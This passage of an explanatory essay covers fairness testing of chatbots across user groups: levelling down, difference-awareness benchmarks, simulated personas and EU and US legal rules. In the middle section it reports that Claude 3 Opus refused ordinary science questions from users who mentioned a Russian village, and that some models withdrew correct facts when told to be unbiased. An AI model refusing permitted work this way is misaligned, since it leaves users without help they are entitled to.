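A more practical reply is that levelling down sometimes has good indirect effects. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this for some scarce goods. A US college that spends heavily on men's sport may be unable to afford the same for women, so it may have to cut the men's budget to treat both fairly. But good chatbot answers aren't scarce, because one user's correct answer takes nothing from another user. Levelling down can also express contempt. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them instead, and in 1971 the US Supreme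 Court allowed the closures.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call a loss to the best-served group levelling down only when it isn't necessary for anyone else's gain. Model B scores two points lower than A in the largest group. If the developer could have built a model that scored 92%, 84% and 70%, that loss was unnecessary. If no such model is feasible, the smallest group's 30-point gain required the loss, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the gain justifies it. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting minimum rates for each group instead of requiring equal ones. This seems the better default for a chatbot, because a developer can't meet a minimum by making somebody's service worse.

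### Adapting to a user or stereotyping them

Giving everyone the same answer would rule out some useful differences, because the right answer sometimes depends on the group. If a shop bans headwear, US law may require an exception for an applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap. Yet when Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, they found that 32 reward models for ignoring differences between groups.

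The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half of the questions call for a distinction between groups and half call for equal treatment. They used two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where groups should be treated equally)

Suppose a model draws the correct distinction on 700 of the 1,000 questions that need one, and draws a distinction on 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 70% and its contextual awareness is 700 / 900, or 78%.

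GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased nearly always lowered their difference awareness. Some models then withdrew correct facts, such as that women are overrepresented in a particular occupation. Prompts that encouraged more distinctions between groups also produced more unjustified ones. These tests date from late 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. Most of the questions also concern groups that a user asks about, not the user's own group.

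When a model adapts its answers to a user's identity, whether this is unfair depends largely on what it bases the adaptation on. Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic labels most defensible for defining and auditing groups, not for assuming what a member thinks. Users express a need when they ask for simple English, but not when they mention growing up in a Russian village. Claude 3 Opus was therefore stereotyping such villagers when it refused to answer their ordinary science questions in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues.

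Even an accurate generalisation can lead to bad service. If 60% of second-language writers want simpler words, simplifying every answer disappoints the other 40%. Asking each user, or waiting for a request, avoids most of those mistakes but takes an extra message.

Identity matters more when it changes the correct answer. In Pfohl and colleagues' analysis, knowing a person's group improves a prediction only if it adds information missing from the other inputs. When they predicted Americans' circumstances from census survey data, race and ethnicity improved predictions of public health insurance for nearly every group, but made less difference to predictions of income. Similarly, a chatbot needs to know a user's country to give the local speed limit, but not to explain why ice floats. If the model has to guess the country, it can say which one it assumed so that the user can correct it.

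### Collecting traits and naming groups

Testers can't compute a group's score without knowing who belongs to the group, but asking people about their ethnicity, health or religion creates a record that could harm them if it leaked. Guessing these traits from names or writing style avoids asking, but it mislabels some people and takes away people's choice about what to reveal. Barocas and colleagues point out that the design of a group-by-group test can help or harm the people whose data it uses.

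A reasonable compromise is to make the questions optional, store the answers separately from the conversations, and publish results only for groups large enough to protect their members' privacy. The drawback is that the published results will leave out very small groups, whose members are the easiest to identify.

Whoever writes the list of groups decides which problems a test can find. If a form offers only "Asian", the results can't show that a chatbot serves Vietnamese speakers badly. Members of the groups can help choose the categories and check whether the outcomes matter to them. For studies that use simulated people, Kutzner and colleagues treat fairness as something to measure, by checking the error for each group, documenting how researchers made the personas and testing whether the simulation preserves the variety within each group.

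Involving people in designing their simulated counterparts doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to create AI agents that would answer questions about household energy on their behalf. Most of them felt well represented, and some thought the agent expressed their preferences better than they could. But when Fell gave the people and their agents the same scenarios, their answers matched only partly, and the agents were more decisive and more alike than the people. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it is a good reason to check how a simulated user behaves, even when the person it represents approves of it.

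### Simulated people in place of minorities

When a model simulates a group of users poorly, the score is less accurate. The simulation can also wrong the group, because researchers may treat the model's imitation as what the group's members would say themselves. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some people answered questions as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

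On questions about daily life and politics, models playing a non-binary person or a person with impaired vision often resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than the group's own answers. In one reply about immigration, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. The researchers attribute this to the training data. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so much of the text that names a group comes from people outside it.

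The models' answers were also less varied than people's. 100 replies from GPT-4 typically covered only about three of the five categories the researchers used to sort answers. Raising GPT-4's randomness setting made its answers incoherent before they were as varied in meaning as people's. Using names typical of Black Americans instead of the label "Black" usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, but didn't remove the problem.

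These models date from 2023, but the researchers expect the faults to persist in models that learn mainly by predicting online text. They object most to simulating answers that depend on experience of belonging to a group, such as what it is like to be a woman in the US. They object less when the aim is to explore a wide range of reactions, but that rarely requires demographic labels. Personas that described hobbies, pets and favourite meals usually produced a wider range of answers than personas defined by race or gender.

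Simulation can still be justified when recruitment is impractical or risky. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that researchers may want it for pilot studies, when human participants would cost too much, or when the material could distress them. For example, researchers shouldn't use people in a suicidal crisis to test whether a chatbot makes the crisis worse. Simulated users can expose dangerous replies first, and clinicians and people who have recovered from a crisis can judge whether the conversations are realistic. A dangerous reply to a realistic message is reason enough to fix the model, but safe replies are much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because real users may write things the simulator never would.

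### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of *high-risk* systems to document how accurate those systems are, both overall and for the specific groups of people customers will use them on. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because many people use it.

The duty therefore mostly concerns people whom a system assesses, such as job applicants, not people who chat with it. A chatbot that marks pupils' work is an exception, since the pupils may also be its users. According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, so borderline cases may become clearer.

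The documentation duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices, the duty starts in August 2028.

The same amendment may make testing easier. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a new Article 4a, which gives companies a legal basis for using special-category data to detect bias. Under EU data law, this category includes ethnicity, religion, health and political opinions, but not age or gender. A European test that compared users by ethnicity and politics, as HUMAINE does in the US and the UK, would use such data. The new basis covers only what Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls "certain bias-detection processing", so it is not a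 general permission to collect sensitive traits.

In the US, people sometimes borrow the *four-fifths rule* from employment guidelines issued in 1978. The rule compares the share of applicants an employer selects from each racial, ethnic or gender group. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.70. Regulators would generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that the selection method disadvantages women, though the employer could still defend the method as necessary for the job.

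By this rule, models A and B both fail, with ratios of 0.43 and 0.78. But the rule is a poor test of chat quality because a ratio of success rates doesn't show the level of service and can pass despite a large difference in failures. For example, success rates of 96% and 80% pass, although the model fails the second group five times as often. The ratio can also depend on the scale, because many ratings, unlike hiring rates, have no natural zero. Average ratings of 4.0 and 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5 give a ratio of exactly 0.80, but on a scale from 0 to 4 the same ratings become 3.0 and 2.2, with a ratio of 0.73.

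The guidelines may not last much longer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Constangy's *The Big Ten* describes the plan as aimed at *disparate impact*, the theory that a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its effect on a group. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* explains that the agency now gives priority to *disparate treatment*, in which an employer deliberately treats people differently. Rescinding the guidelines would not abolish disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote them into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.
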